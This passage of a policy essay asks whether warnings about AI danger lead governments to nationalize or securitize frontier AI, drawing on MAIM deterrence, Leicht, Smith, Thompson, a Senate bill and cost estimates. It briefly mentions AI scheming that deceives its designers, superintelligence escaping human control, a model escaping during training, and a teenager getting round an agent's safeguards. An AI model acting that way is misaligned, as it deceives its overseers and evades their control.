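In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who took the danger as seriously as Aschenbrenner did, gave the opposite advice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the countermeasures it was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company with defence contracts.

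The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if a state tries to build a superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, whether they expect the state to keep control of the system or lose it. If the state keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' security, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the rivals. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and as a last resort could bomb the data centres.

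A government that expects others to sabotage its bid for superintelligence gains little by starting one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and expect it to become the norm. For MAIM to work, they write in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States must expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks and make clear that it would retaliate against a rival's project.

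Both proposals start from the beliefs that superintelligence could escape human control and that it could give one country decisive power. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could get far enough ahead to make the technology safe, provided it keeps its secrets. Hendrycks and his co-authors think China would respond before this happened, as Washington would if the positions were reversed. They disagree about what rivals would do, and making the warning stronger or weaker would not settle that. So a belief in catastrophic danger does not by itself imply a centralized project. Sacks, in his remark about inviting nationalization, treats the step from one to the other as almost automatic.

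However, *Superintelligence Strategy* still depends on other kinds of state control, and it would not satisfy someone who wants to keep AI out of the hands of security agencies. Under MAIM, the companies keep their owners, but intelligence services watch foreign laboratories and prepare to sabotage them, and governments guard advanced chips much as they guard nuclear materials.

The mechanism also has problems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is promising, partly because it slows both sides down, but that it probably couldn't halt progress permanently and could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a government could enforce the threat only with missiles, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Governments would also need to recognize when to act. Nuclear powers know what a missile launch looks like, but a training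 run for a superintelligence may look much like one for an ordinary commercial model. These are serious objections to relying on MAIM, but they don't justify a race, which some critics call a "Manhattan Trap" for similar reasons.

### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

*Superintelligence Strategy* and *Situational Awareness* both assume that security agencies will soon take a leading part in AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, published a week after *Superintelligence Strategy*, Anton Leicht argued that people who predict this are helping to make it happen. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, to mean any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial control to national security control.

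He thinks three groups gain from the prediction. The leading developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, since a start-up finds it much harder to displace an established defence contractor than another software company. Companies that sell AI to the military profit more directly, because Pentagon contracts can provide income for years. Safety advocates were tempted to describe AI as a strategic weapon because Republicans, who had little wish to regulate a commercial product in early 2025, might agree to make a weapon safer.

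Researchers and policy organizations then hear influential people say that AI is becoming a security matter, and they rewrite their own proposals to suit. Leicht concedes that this is reasonable for each of them, since a proposal should fit the policy that is coming. But as more money, drafts and attention go to the predicted policy, it becomes more likely, and people stop asking whether it is a good idea. Leicht jokes, "Quick, rename the safety institute!", which the British government had done the month before.

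Leicht's charge is close to Futerman's complaint about Aschenbrenner, but it covers many more people, including some who never mention a race. Sacks wants the people giving warnings to stop talking about catastrophe, whereas Leicht objects only to the prediction that the Pentagon will take over AI. He would advise them to stop calling state control inevitable, which they could do while still saying that AI might kill everyone.

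Leicht's account of the incentives is plausible but incomplete. A developer that wants protection from competitors also risks losing control of its own models, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Even if people would gain from a prediction, they may have made it for other reasons. Leicht admits that some of them may be right about the security risks, and that others may say "the government will step in" to mean that AI will be very important.

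Some documentary evidence supports the way he thinks the prediction spreads. *America's Superintelligence Project* introduces its plan by referring to "growing calls" for the government to get involved. It cites the Commission's recommendation and says that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays. Within a year, a forecast that its author called descriptive had become part of the case for a detailed plan. This shows that writers influenced other writers, but not that any official acted because of them.

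### Leicht's evidence after 2025

When Leicht wrote, he had a good deal of evidence that the United States was not securitizing AI. AI contracts were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget, and he saw no sign that it was hiring leading researchers or buying many chips. In January 2025 Trump had announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI. He spoke almost entirely of civilian matters, although OpenAI stressed the geopolitical benefits. China's government also seemed much less involved with its AI companies than with its arms makers.

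Officials' language changed soon afterwards. The Commerce Department renamed its own institute three months after Leicht's joke, and Trump compared an AI programme to the Manhattan Project ten months after the Stargate announcement. The larger changes came in June 2026, when the NSA gained a new role in testing models and the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic. Both moved decisions about AI toward national security officials. That counts as securitization on Leicht's own definition, so his evidence that it was not happening is out of date.

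His explanation for it has held up better, at least in part. He named two political obstacles, the cost to taxpayers and the governing coalition's dislike of interfering with business. Cost is still an obstacle. Private investors still pay for frontier models, and Congress, which would not provide $1.2 billion for an AI and quantum office, is far from spending trillions on a merged laboratory. The dislike of interfering with business has proved a weak obstacle, since the government now holds shares in companies and issued the orders of 2026. An order that restricts a model costs the Treasury almost nothing, which may be why this kind of control came before the expensive kind that Aschenbrenner expected.

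Leicht also thought that general AI models had little military value compared with their economic value. That judgement became obsolete when models gained strong hacking abilities, which also complicate his argument about prophecy. If the government acted in June 2026 because the models had become dangerous in the hands of hackers, the forecasters were right, and the government might have acted without their warnings. Leicht had allowed for this, writing that a large enough gain in capability would make some intervention nearly unavoidable.

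A self-fulfilling prediction should produce policy even when the technology has changed little. The renamed institutes and the Manhattan Project comparison fit this pattern fairly well, and neither gave the state control over a company. The June measures fit it badly, because Trump's order told agencies to measure hacking abilities that the models already had and that officials could test themselves without relying on a forecast.

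## Why danger might lead to state ownership and not regulation

The people who called for a Manhattan Project argued mostly from the race with China. Another argument goes directly from the danger of AI to state ownership. The critics' fourth premise needs something like it, because most warners ask for limits and officials must have some reason to take control instead. The argument has three steps:

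1. Frontier AI can kill people on a large scale, or soon will.
2. States do not leave weapons of that kind in private hands.
3. The state must therefore own frontier AI.

### The weapon inference

The economist Noah Smith set out these steps in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He starts from the idea that a state needs a monopoly on force, since a private army that could defeat it could also ignore its laws. He writes that this is why an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. People in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Smith argues that a company that insists on full control of such AI is in effect asking to own nuclear weapons, which he thinks no government will allow. He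 expects any state to try to seize control "in some way" once AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

The second step is false as it stands. Private companies build most American weapons, and contractors run the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. Smith's tank is a poor example, because federal law lets a private person own a tank with a working gun after registering the gun and passing a background check. Private laboratories can keep anthrax bacteria if they register with the government and accept inspections. The state reserves a few things for itself, such as nuclear bombs and the last stocks of smallpox virus, but these have almost no civilian use.

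A weaker version of the second step is true. States insist on deciding who may use very destructive weapons, and they can usually do so without owning the companies that make them. Controlling use without ownership is harder with AI, because an AI company uses its own models every day and sells access to millions of people, whereas a missile maker has few permitted customers and doesn't fire the missiles itself.

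In the second half of his post, Smith uses the same comparison to argue for regulation. He imagines an angry teenager who gets around the safeguards on an AI agent and has it order a lethal virus from a laboratory. He is alarmed that the public can use such agents with no licensing or monitoring. Society accepts cars, which can also kill crowds, because banning them would ruin the economy, and he recognizes that AI agents have a similar economic value. The comparison therefore leads Smith both to expect the state to seize the company and to ask why its customers' use of AI isn't regulated.

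### Thompson's two options

Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery made a similar argument in an essay on Anthropic that Gruber (2026) quotes at length. Thompson writes that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argues that to the extent that Amodei is right, he is building a power base that could rival the armed forces. In Thompson's view, either Anthropic accepts "a subservient position" and leaves decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

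Neither option is state ownership. A company that chose subservience would keep its shareholders and its other customers, however dangerous its models were. In Thompson's essay, the government acts because a powerful company refuses its orders, so he is arguing for government control over how the military uses AI, and only when a company resists.

Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, called the essay a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a defence of elected government against rule by corporations. Thompson told the technology talk show TBPN that he had not meant to say whether the government was right, and that he regretted not making that clear. He wanted Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance so that limits on military use would not depend on one executive's judgement.

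Thompson complained that Amodei kept making the nuclear comparison without thinking about how a government would react to a private nuclear power. Sacks makes much the same complaint. But Thompson's own theory is that governments respond to power, so officials would notice a company that could rival the military whatever its chief executive said. If the theory is right, dropping the comparison would have gained Anthropic very little.

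Thompson also gave two reasons why AI is harder for a state to own than the bomb was. First, a model is software, which is harder to track and intercept than nuclear material. Second, the government paid for the bomb, but private companies are paying for most of AI. Their spending on AI equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, by his estimate, while government contracts for AI are worth single-digit billions. Only companies that sell to everyone can afford to spend that much. He recalled that Robert Noyce of Intel sold chips to the government but refused to design them for it, because its orders were guaranteed but small. A state that took over an AI company would have to keep serving its commercial customers or replace their revenue with taxes.

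### Karp and Altman

Two executives brought up nationalization within days of Thompson's essay without relying on the idea that AI is a weapon. Karp's reasons were lost white-collar jobs and companies that refuse to serve the military. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, quotes his fear of a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree only that the state should nationalize the industry. She adds that Karp has a stake in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon because Palantir builds its military software on models such as Anthropic's Claude, and a government ban on Anthropic would force Palantir to rebuild its products mid-contract.

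In March Karp had used the prospect of nationalization to urge AI companies to cooperate with the military, but in September he used it to question their motives. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), he told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about government intervention because they wanted to shed their legal liabilities, for instance over copyright, and steady their finances as freely available models took business from them. But the companies had asked for regulation, and Il Foglio notes that neither Amodei nor Altman had mentioned nationalization.

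Altman was defending OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon when he said that a government project to build AGI might be better. OpenAI had agreed to the contract hours after the administration called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Altman took questions about the deal on X that weekend. Many were essentially about whether the government should nationalize AI, and he made the remark in reply to these. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that Altman opposed the label and wanted to calm the dispute.

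His reason, as Kahn reports it, was democratic accountability. He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to voters. He said the thought of AI companies behaving as if they outranked the government terrified him, as would a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance. He had good reason to sound deferential that weekend, but he said he had held the view for a long time. If so, one of the most prominent people warning about AI has some sympathy for state development, for a reason that does not depend on AI being able to kill people.

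### Ackerman's case for seizure

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, concludes from the danger of AI that the state should own it. In his column of 30 October, he cited warnings from two people who had worked in the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

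However, Ackerman also suspects that such forecasts are a way to inflate the companies' value before they sell shares to the public. He writes that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, and he thinks they may be doing both. In either case, he would take AI away from its owners. Predictions of extinction make his column more urgent, but without them he could still argue from lost jobs, a financial bubble and the companies' ties to the security agencies.

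Ackerman also turns a request for regulation into an argument for state ownership. By his account, Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because a law can set a threshold for blocking a release and still leave developers liable for smaller harms. But almost any safety rule tolerates some risk, and a reader who already thinks of AI as a weapon of mass destruction may find any tolerated risk outrageous. This seems the most plausible way for a warning to lead someone to favor ownership over regulation.

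Some readers took Ackerman's column as a call for a bailout, and one told him how much France had paid the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners of AI companies should get nothing. He called it "a sovereignty question" and proposed using the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies.

The law is against Ackerman, because the part of that act that let the government requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court also stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress in 1952, during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners. Ackerman says he wants the American left to get used to the idea of taking industries from their owners. His column shows that the weapon inference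 persuades some people outside government, but not that it persuades officials.

### A bill that mentions nationalization

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, is the clearest official text connecting AI danger to state ownership. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), the same threshold used in Biden's 2023 executive order.

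Under the bill, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

The testers would estimate how likely each system was to cause various kinds of harm. Some of these harms are familiar, such as a foreign adversary using the system as a weapon, or threats to power grids and other critical infrastructure. Others are described in the language of people who warn about AI danger, including a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. Hawley and Blumenthal also include the danger in their definition of artificial superintelligence. Such an AI must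 match or exceed people at most tasks, work on its own for long periods, and have the potential to alter itself in ways that could escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Section 5(b)(8) requires the department to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The clause doesn't mention China or military advantage. Two senators raised nationalization as a possible response to a threat to humanity, without recasting it as a threat from a rival country. This is the best documentary evidence for the fourth premise, and their wording makes it hard to believe that the warnings had no influence.

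Still, the bill would not nationalize anything. The department would propose options, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry any of them out. The department would mainly produce a plan, due within 360 days, that recommends standards, certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and most bills get no further than committee.

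Hawley and Blumenthal had also started with licensing. In May 2023 Altman told their subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September the senators published a framework built around a licensing body. Two years later they added nationalization to the list of options. They may have grown more worried, or they may have wanted a stronger measure after Congress ignored licensing.

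Some people who warn about AI danger were pleased that the bill left nationalization open. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) was written by a member of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have warned about superintelligence for two decades. He welcomed that "even nationalization is on the table", which he took as a sign that the senators were serious. His main complaints were that the bill did nothing about development abroad and did not require companies to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The second gap may be smaller than he thinks, since the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run.

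His reaction shows a problem with the fourth premise, in which taking control and imposing limits are alternatives. The bill's wording includes "preventing or managing" superintelligence, and a government could nationalize a company to shut down its most dangerous work. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it could support state ownership for this reason alone.

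### Dangerous industries in private hands

Governments have usually dealt with dangerous civilian technologies by licensing them. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed about a hundred people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, rather than by taking over the drug industry.

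Aviation suggests that danger alone does not lead to state ownership. The Federal Aviation Administration approves each aircraft design, each factory and each aircraft. After hijackers used airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, Congress made the federal government responsible for screening passengers and their bags, which airlines had been paying private contractors to do. The airlines and the aircraft makers stayed private.

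Nuclear power is the closest of these cases to AI, because a reactor and a bomb draw on the same science. The 1954 law let private companies own reactors under licence. No insurer would cover the worst possible accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised public money for some of the damage beyond their insurance. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now work full time at every plant.

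These cases are strong evidence against the claim that danger by itself leads to state ownership. They give less reason to think that licensing would work for AI. Regulators learned from accidents that killed hundreds of people, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Licensing can also fail when the regulator depends on the company's expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators would probably depend on the companies even more. But even after the MAX crashes, hardly anyone proposed that the government buy Boeing. It grounded the aircraft for 20 months and tightened its supervision of the company.

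Adam Thierer thinks the same kind of answer would work for AI. In his article for the R Street Institute, he rejects both full state ownership and "soft" arrangements such as equity stakes, because both replace competition with political decisions. If the government owned part of an AI system, officials would have to choose which companies deserved support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

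Thierer is arguing about what governments should do, and officials may ignore him. But he also notes that calls for nationalization came after the release of ChatGPT, and again after Anthropic said that Mythos was too powerful for immediate public release. This timing fits the critics' argument that warnings prompt such calls, but it fits the rival explanation, that capabilities prompt them, equally well, because both times a much more capable model had appeared along with the talk about it.

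### Control in pieces

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, accepted in 2024 that national security worries would push the US government to control frontier AI, but expected it to do so without seizing the companies. The industry had over $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers. Several of the leading developers were parts of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which had built their long-term plans around AI and could afford to fight a takeover in court and in Congress. Officials also believed that private competition had put the United States ahead.

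Cheng and Katzke predicted that the government would combine smaller measures until its concerns were addressed, and would consider full ownership only as a last resort. They listed 13 sets of measures, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, could range from access to a company's data to permanent government staff in its offices, like the inspectors at nuclear plants. Limits on customers could range from a list of the largest ones to a government agency as the only distributor.

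The mixture of testing, contracts and orders that followed in 2026 looks much more like their forecast than like Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory. But the forecast was easy to fulfil, since almost any new rule would count toward it. They may also have been too confident that seizing giant companies is impractical. One of their own examples is the government's 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages. Regulators took control of both companies over one weekend, and the government gained the right to acquire almost 80% of the shares for next to nothing. Congress had passed the necessary law only weeks before. Unlike the leading AI developers, the two companies were close to collapse, but the case shows that a government can quickly take over even a very large company in an emergency.

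### Shares for other reasons

Many proposals for public ownership have little to do with danger. Sanders bases his claim to half the shares in the largest AI companies on the books, songs, computer code and conversations that went into their models, which he calls "our collective intelligence". According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which calls the plan the worst idea of Sanders's career, the companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in shares to a government-run fund, and the government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions that it thought would hurt citizens. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* considers this plan far less likely than the consortium that Aschenbrenner thought would form for national security reasons.

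The two kinds of proposal differ in what the shares allow the government to do. Dividends are enough if the purpose is to spread wealth, but the government needs a veto if the purpose is safety. The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed is of the first kind, since its supporters described it as a way for citizens to share in the gains from AI. The Trump administration's "golden share" in U.S. Steel is of the second kind, because it gives the government unusual power over the company's operations. Sanders wants both money and a veto, but only the veto is relevant to preventing harm.

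Companies may have their own reasons to offer the government shares. Kalash suggests that a small public stake could serve them as political insurance and might cost them less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. He also warns that a government that profits from an AI company may be slower to investigate it or make it pay for harm, so he would put any shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power. If he is right, a public stake could weaken regulation of a dangerous product, which is the opposite of what people worried about danger would want from state ownership.

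Republicans have also taken up the idea of public stakes, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks them for doing so after years of calling Democrats socialists. Il Foglio reports that Italy's Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI so that public institutions will not depend on large technology companies. None of these proposals depends on the premise that AI is a weapon, so counting them as responses to the warnings would make the critics' case look stronger than it is.

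### What pushes toward ownership and what toward licensing

Several features of AI give governments reason to own it rather than regulate it. A company might gain enough power from its models to defy the government, and a licence would not restrain it. This is the strongest reason Smith and Thompson give, although Thompson accepted that current models came nowhere near rivalling the military. AI can also do harm before release, if a model escapes control during training or thieves copy its weights, and a pre-release test would come too late to prevent either. A government would also have reason to own a model if it wanted to use the model in weapons and keep it from everyone else.

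Other features of AI make licensing more likely. Millions of civilians use frontier AI, and their payments help cover costs that governments have so far declined to bear. Much of the harm officials worry about today, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, comes from what users do, and a regulator can limit who gets access to a model without owning the company that built it. Several companies in more than one country build similar models, so buying one company would not give a government control of the technology. Testers can already measure some dangerous abilities, including hacking, before a model is released.

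The features that favour licensing are stronger at present. The danger of harm inside an AI company calls for closer supervision than a drug maker gets, but resident inspectors and strict security rules could provide much of that without a change of owner. The case for state ownership would grow stronger if one company pulled far ahead of the others, if inspectors could no longer tell what a model could do, or if a company openly refused to obey a lawful order. An official who believes that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon has good reason to want control over its use. To conclude that the state must own it, he would also have to believe that licences and inspections could not provide that control.

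## Whether limits on companies move the work into the state

A government that licenses AI companies can also refuse them permission to build a system. The critics' fifth premise is that if the military or the intelligence agencies still want that system, they may build it themselves. Displacement is the movement of research into state programmes after a limit on private companies. If it happens, people who ask for limits will get less restraint than they wanted and more secrecy.

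*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that limits on private companies shift AI capability to state organizations with less oversight. According to the essay, many proposals for a pause, including the open letter of March 2023 that asked for six months, target companies and don't mention state programmes, although a military AI that escapes control is no safer than a commercial one. This is a little unfair to the letter, which called for the pause to include "all key actors". The essay gives no example of a limit that moved work into the state. It mentions 2024 agreements that gave American defence and intelligence agencies access to Anthropic's and Meta's models, but the companies were free to train whatever models they liked when they signed them.

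Some people would welcome a move of AI work into the state. *Should we nationalize AI development?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who admits to knowing little about the subject, suggests that the US government ban private work on AGI and set up an agency to hire the researchers who lose their jobs.

### What displacement requires

For a limit to move work into the state, five things have to be true:

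1. The limit stops work that companies would otherwise do.
2. Officials still want what the work would have produced.
3. The limit doesn't bind the state.
4. No company outside the limit can supply the same thing.
5. The state can get the researchers, the computing power and the money.

The easiest condition to meet is that the limits exempt the government. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organization does the work. In the United States, a state legislature can't regulate federal agencies. Congress could write a limit that covered the Pentagon, but it would have to do so deliberately.

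Limits on companies move the work into the state only if officials think a system is too dangerous for companies but safe enough for themselves. People think this way about weapons, but not about a system they believe nobody could control.

The government would also have trouble staffing the work. The LessWrong essay quotes Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, who expects a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere if the government restricted publication. Many researchers are also foreign citizens, who would struggle to get security clearances. Researchers might accept restrictions on publishing during a war, as physicists did in 1942, but they probably wouldn't over a licensing dispute.

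However, the state may not need to hire anyone. The cheapest way to use an exemption would be to pay the same companies to do the forbidden work under a defence contract, which the EU's wording seems to allow. The researchers and machines would stay where they were, but officials would decide what the company trained and who saw the result.

### Limits on release, training and automated research

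A limit on release leaves the state little reason to build its own model, because one already exists and officials only need to ask for it. But it does give them a reason to control who else gets the model, and the Trump administration tried to do so in the summer of 2026. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin 2026). In August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models through the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). State control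 increased, but OpenAI and Anthropic still built the models.

If a limit stops a company from training a model, the model won't exist unless someone else makes it. A government agency that wanted the model would have to train it or exempt a contractor from the limit. Limits on training are therefore the kind most likely to move the work into the state, especially if a rival country is free to train models of the same size.

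Limits on automated AI research would restrict the use of AI systems to design and test their successors with little human involvement. This research speeds up AI progress rather than producing a particular weapon, so a state would pursue it almost entirely out of fear of falling behind. A government that already had a capable model and a large stock of chips could do the research with few people and hide it more easily than a new data centre. But it would first need a frontier research programme to speed up, and the US government does not have one. For now, a limit on automated research would more likely lead to a secret contract with one of the companies than to a state laboratory.

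### Why states have left the work to companies

Leicht gives several reasons why a government would leave frontier AI in private hands. Private investors are paying for it, and might stop if the state took over and their returns became doubtful. Progress has come through products that ordinary customers buy, so companies have a motive to improve their models without government direction. American companies also compete hard, whereas a complacent monopoly might have given the state a reason to step in. Finally, a takeover would require political will and public money, which are scarce.

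He contrasts this with the atomic bomb, which might never have existed without government direction and money. He also points out that China has been catching up with many American military technologies, while the United States stays ahead in AI, which its military doesn't run. He asks why the government would disrupt one of the few races the country is winning.

These are good reasons for a state not to take over a thriving industry, but they are much weaker once a limit has stopped the work. After a ban on training above some size, private investors would no longer pay for larger models, revenue from customers would no longer drive their development, and companies would no longer compete to build them. A government takeover wouldn't disrupt this work, because the law would already have stopped it. Only the shortage of public money would become a bigger obstacle, since the state would have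 to replace the lost private investment. This isn't a mistake in Leicht's argument, because he was writing about a prediction that security agencies would take over AI, not about bans. He also allows that a shock could outweigh all of his barriers.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast of enormous investment, AGI and military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows. Several commenters replied that the government could take control without a Manhattan Project. One of them imagined officials offering help with network security in exchange for "a seat at the table". *Whether governments will control AGI is important* describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading company and ask, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress. The requests of summer 2026 looked fairly similar. If the government can get what it wants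 this way, it has even less reason to move the work into the state.

### What a state project would cost

The Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP, 0.4%, was worth about $122 billion in mid-2025, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*. The economy has grown since then, at annual rates of 2.2% and 4.3% in the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and prices have risen as well. If GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, the sum is:

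0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. If the US government spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on the atomic bomb, it would spend about 18% as much as these four companies. At the Apollo programme's peak share, 0.8% of GDP, it would spend about 35% as much.

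Another common comparison corrects only for inflation. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) puts the whole Manhattan Project at around $30 billion in today's prices. The four companies planned to spend that much about every 15 days. Share of GDP is the better guide to what a determined government might spend, because a dollar was a much larger part of the economy in 1944.

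The $725 billion also overstates the companies' lead. Some of it is spent abroad or on ordinary computing, and much of the AI equipment is used to answer customers' requests, not to train new models. Berg and Ho projected that American hardware relevant to AI training would cost about $230 billion a year on average, and $128 billion is more than half of that. Congress gives the armed forces several times as much every year, so it could afford a project on this scale, but it has shown no sign of wanting one.

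The sum changes if the state uses data centres that already exist. Suppose it rents them. Berg and Ho write off hardware over four years, and they assume that hardware makes up about 80% of the total cost of owning and running it. Applied to everything the four companies planned to install in 2026, this gives:

$725 billion ÷ 4 ÷ 0.8 = about $227 billion a year

So $128 billion would rent about 56% of the equipment, compared with the 18% it would buy. The true share would be smaller because the owners would want a profit, though the fact that buildings last longer than four years would raise it. Pooling also helps because the companies split their machines among rival projects. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing American computing power under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much, even with no new power supply, and would move progress forward by about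 a year.

Renting from willing owners is still unlikely at this scale, since the companies need the machines for their customers. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies fill its orders first, but it would have to pay, and companies that lost customers would demand more. It could do this only once or twice, because investors who expected officials to take over new data centres would build fewer, and the government would then have to fund them itself. A ban on large training runs would make renting easier, because owners would have no more profitable use for some of their chips.

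### What followed the limits so far

The EU began to apply its duties on general-purpose AI models in August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Europe also has a growing public computing programme, but it does not take over work that the AI Act had stopped. In February 2025, six months before the duties applied, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. Its reason was that Europe had fallen behind, and the centres are meant to serve companies and researchers.

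California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closer to combining limits on companies with a state programme. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster is meant to give universities and others cheaper access to computing power, so the legislature was trying to spread AI research more widely, not take it over. New York founded its own research computing centre, Empire AI, in 2024, well before its frontier law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier law, but no American state has intelligence agencies that could do what companies are barred from doing.

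The companies' own pauses in 2026 are a better test, because they did stop some training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and in late September it paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Genesis Mission, the largest federal AI programme, grew in the same period, but agencies had committed the $5 billion in July, before the August and September pauses (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

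The companies' pledges to the Mission, then worth $2.4 billion, did come on 8 October, after the pauses, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. They included $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The Department of Energy added $159 million for 12 projects in fields such as fusion and semiconductor design. The companies that had paused training were giving government scientists access to commercial technology, and nobody was moving the paused training into a national laboratory. Together, the federal $5 billion and the companies' $2.4 billion are only about 1% of what the four large companies planned to invest in 2026.

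The administration also did not propose to take over the paused work. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October, said the government should be able to check the companies' safety claims and might use outside auditors, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He opposed a broad slowdown because foreign adversaries would carry on. That view would give an official a reason to have the government continue the work if the companies stopped permanently, but they had stopped only for weeks.

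### The Pentagon's search for another supplier

The Pentagon sought alternatives to Anthropic's products after the company limited their use for surveillance and autonomous weapons, capabilities the Pentagon badly wanted. In March 2026, American forces were using the products in operations in Iran, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin replacing them (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes him as saying the department was bringing several language models into "government-owned environments".

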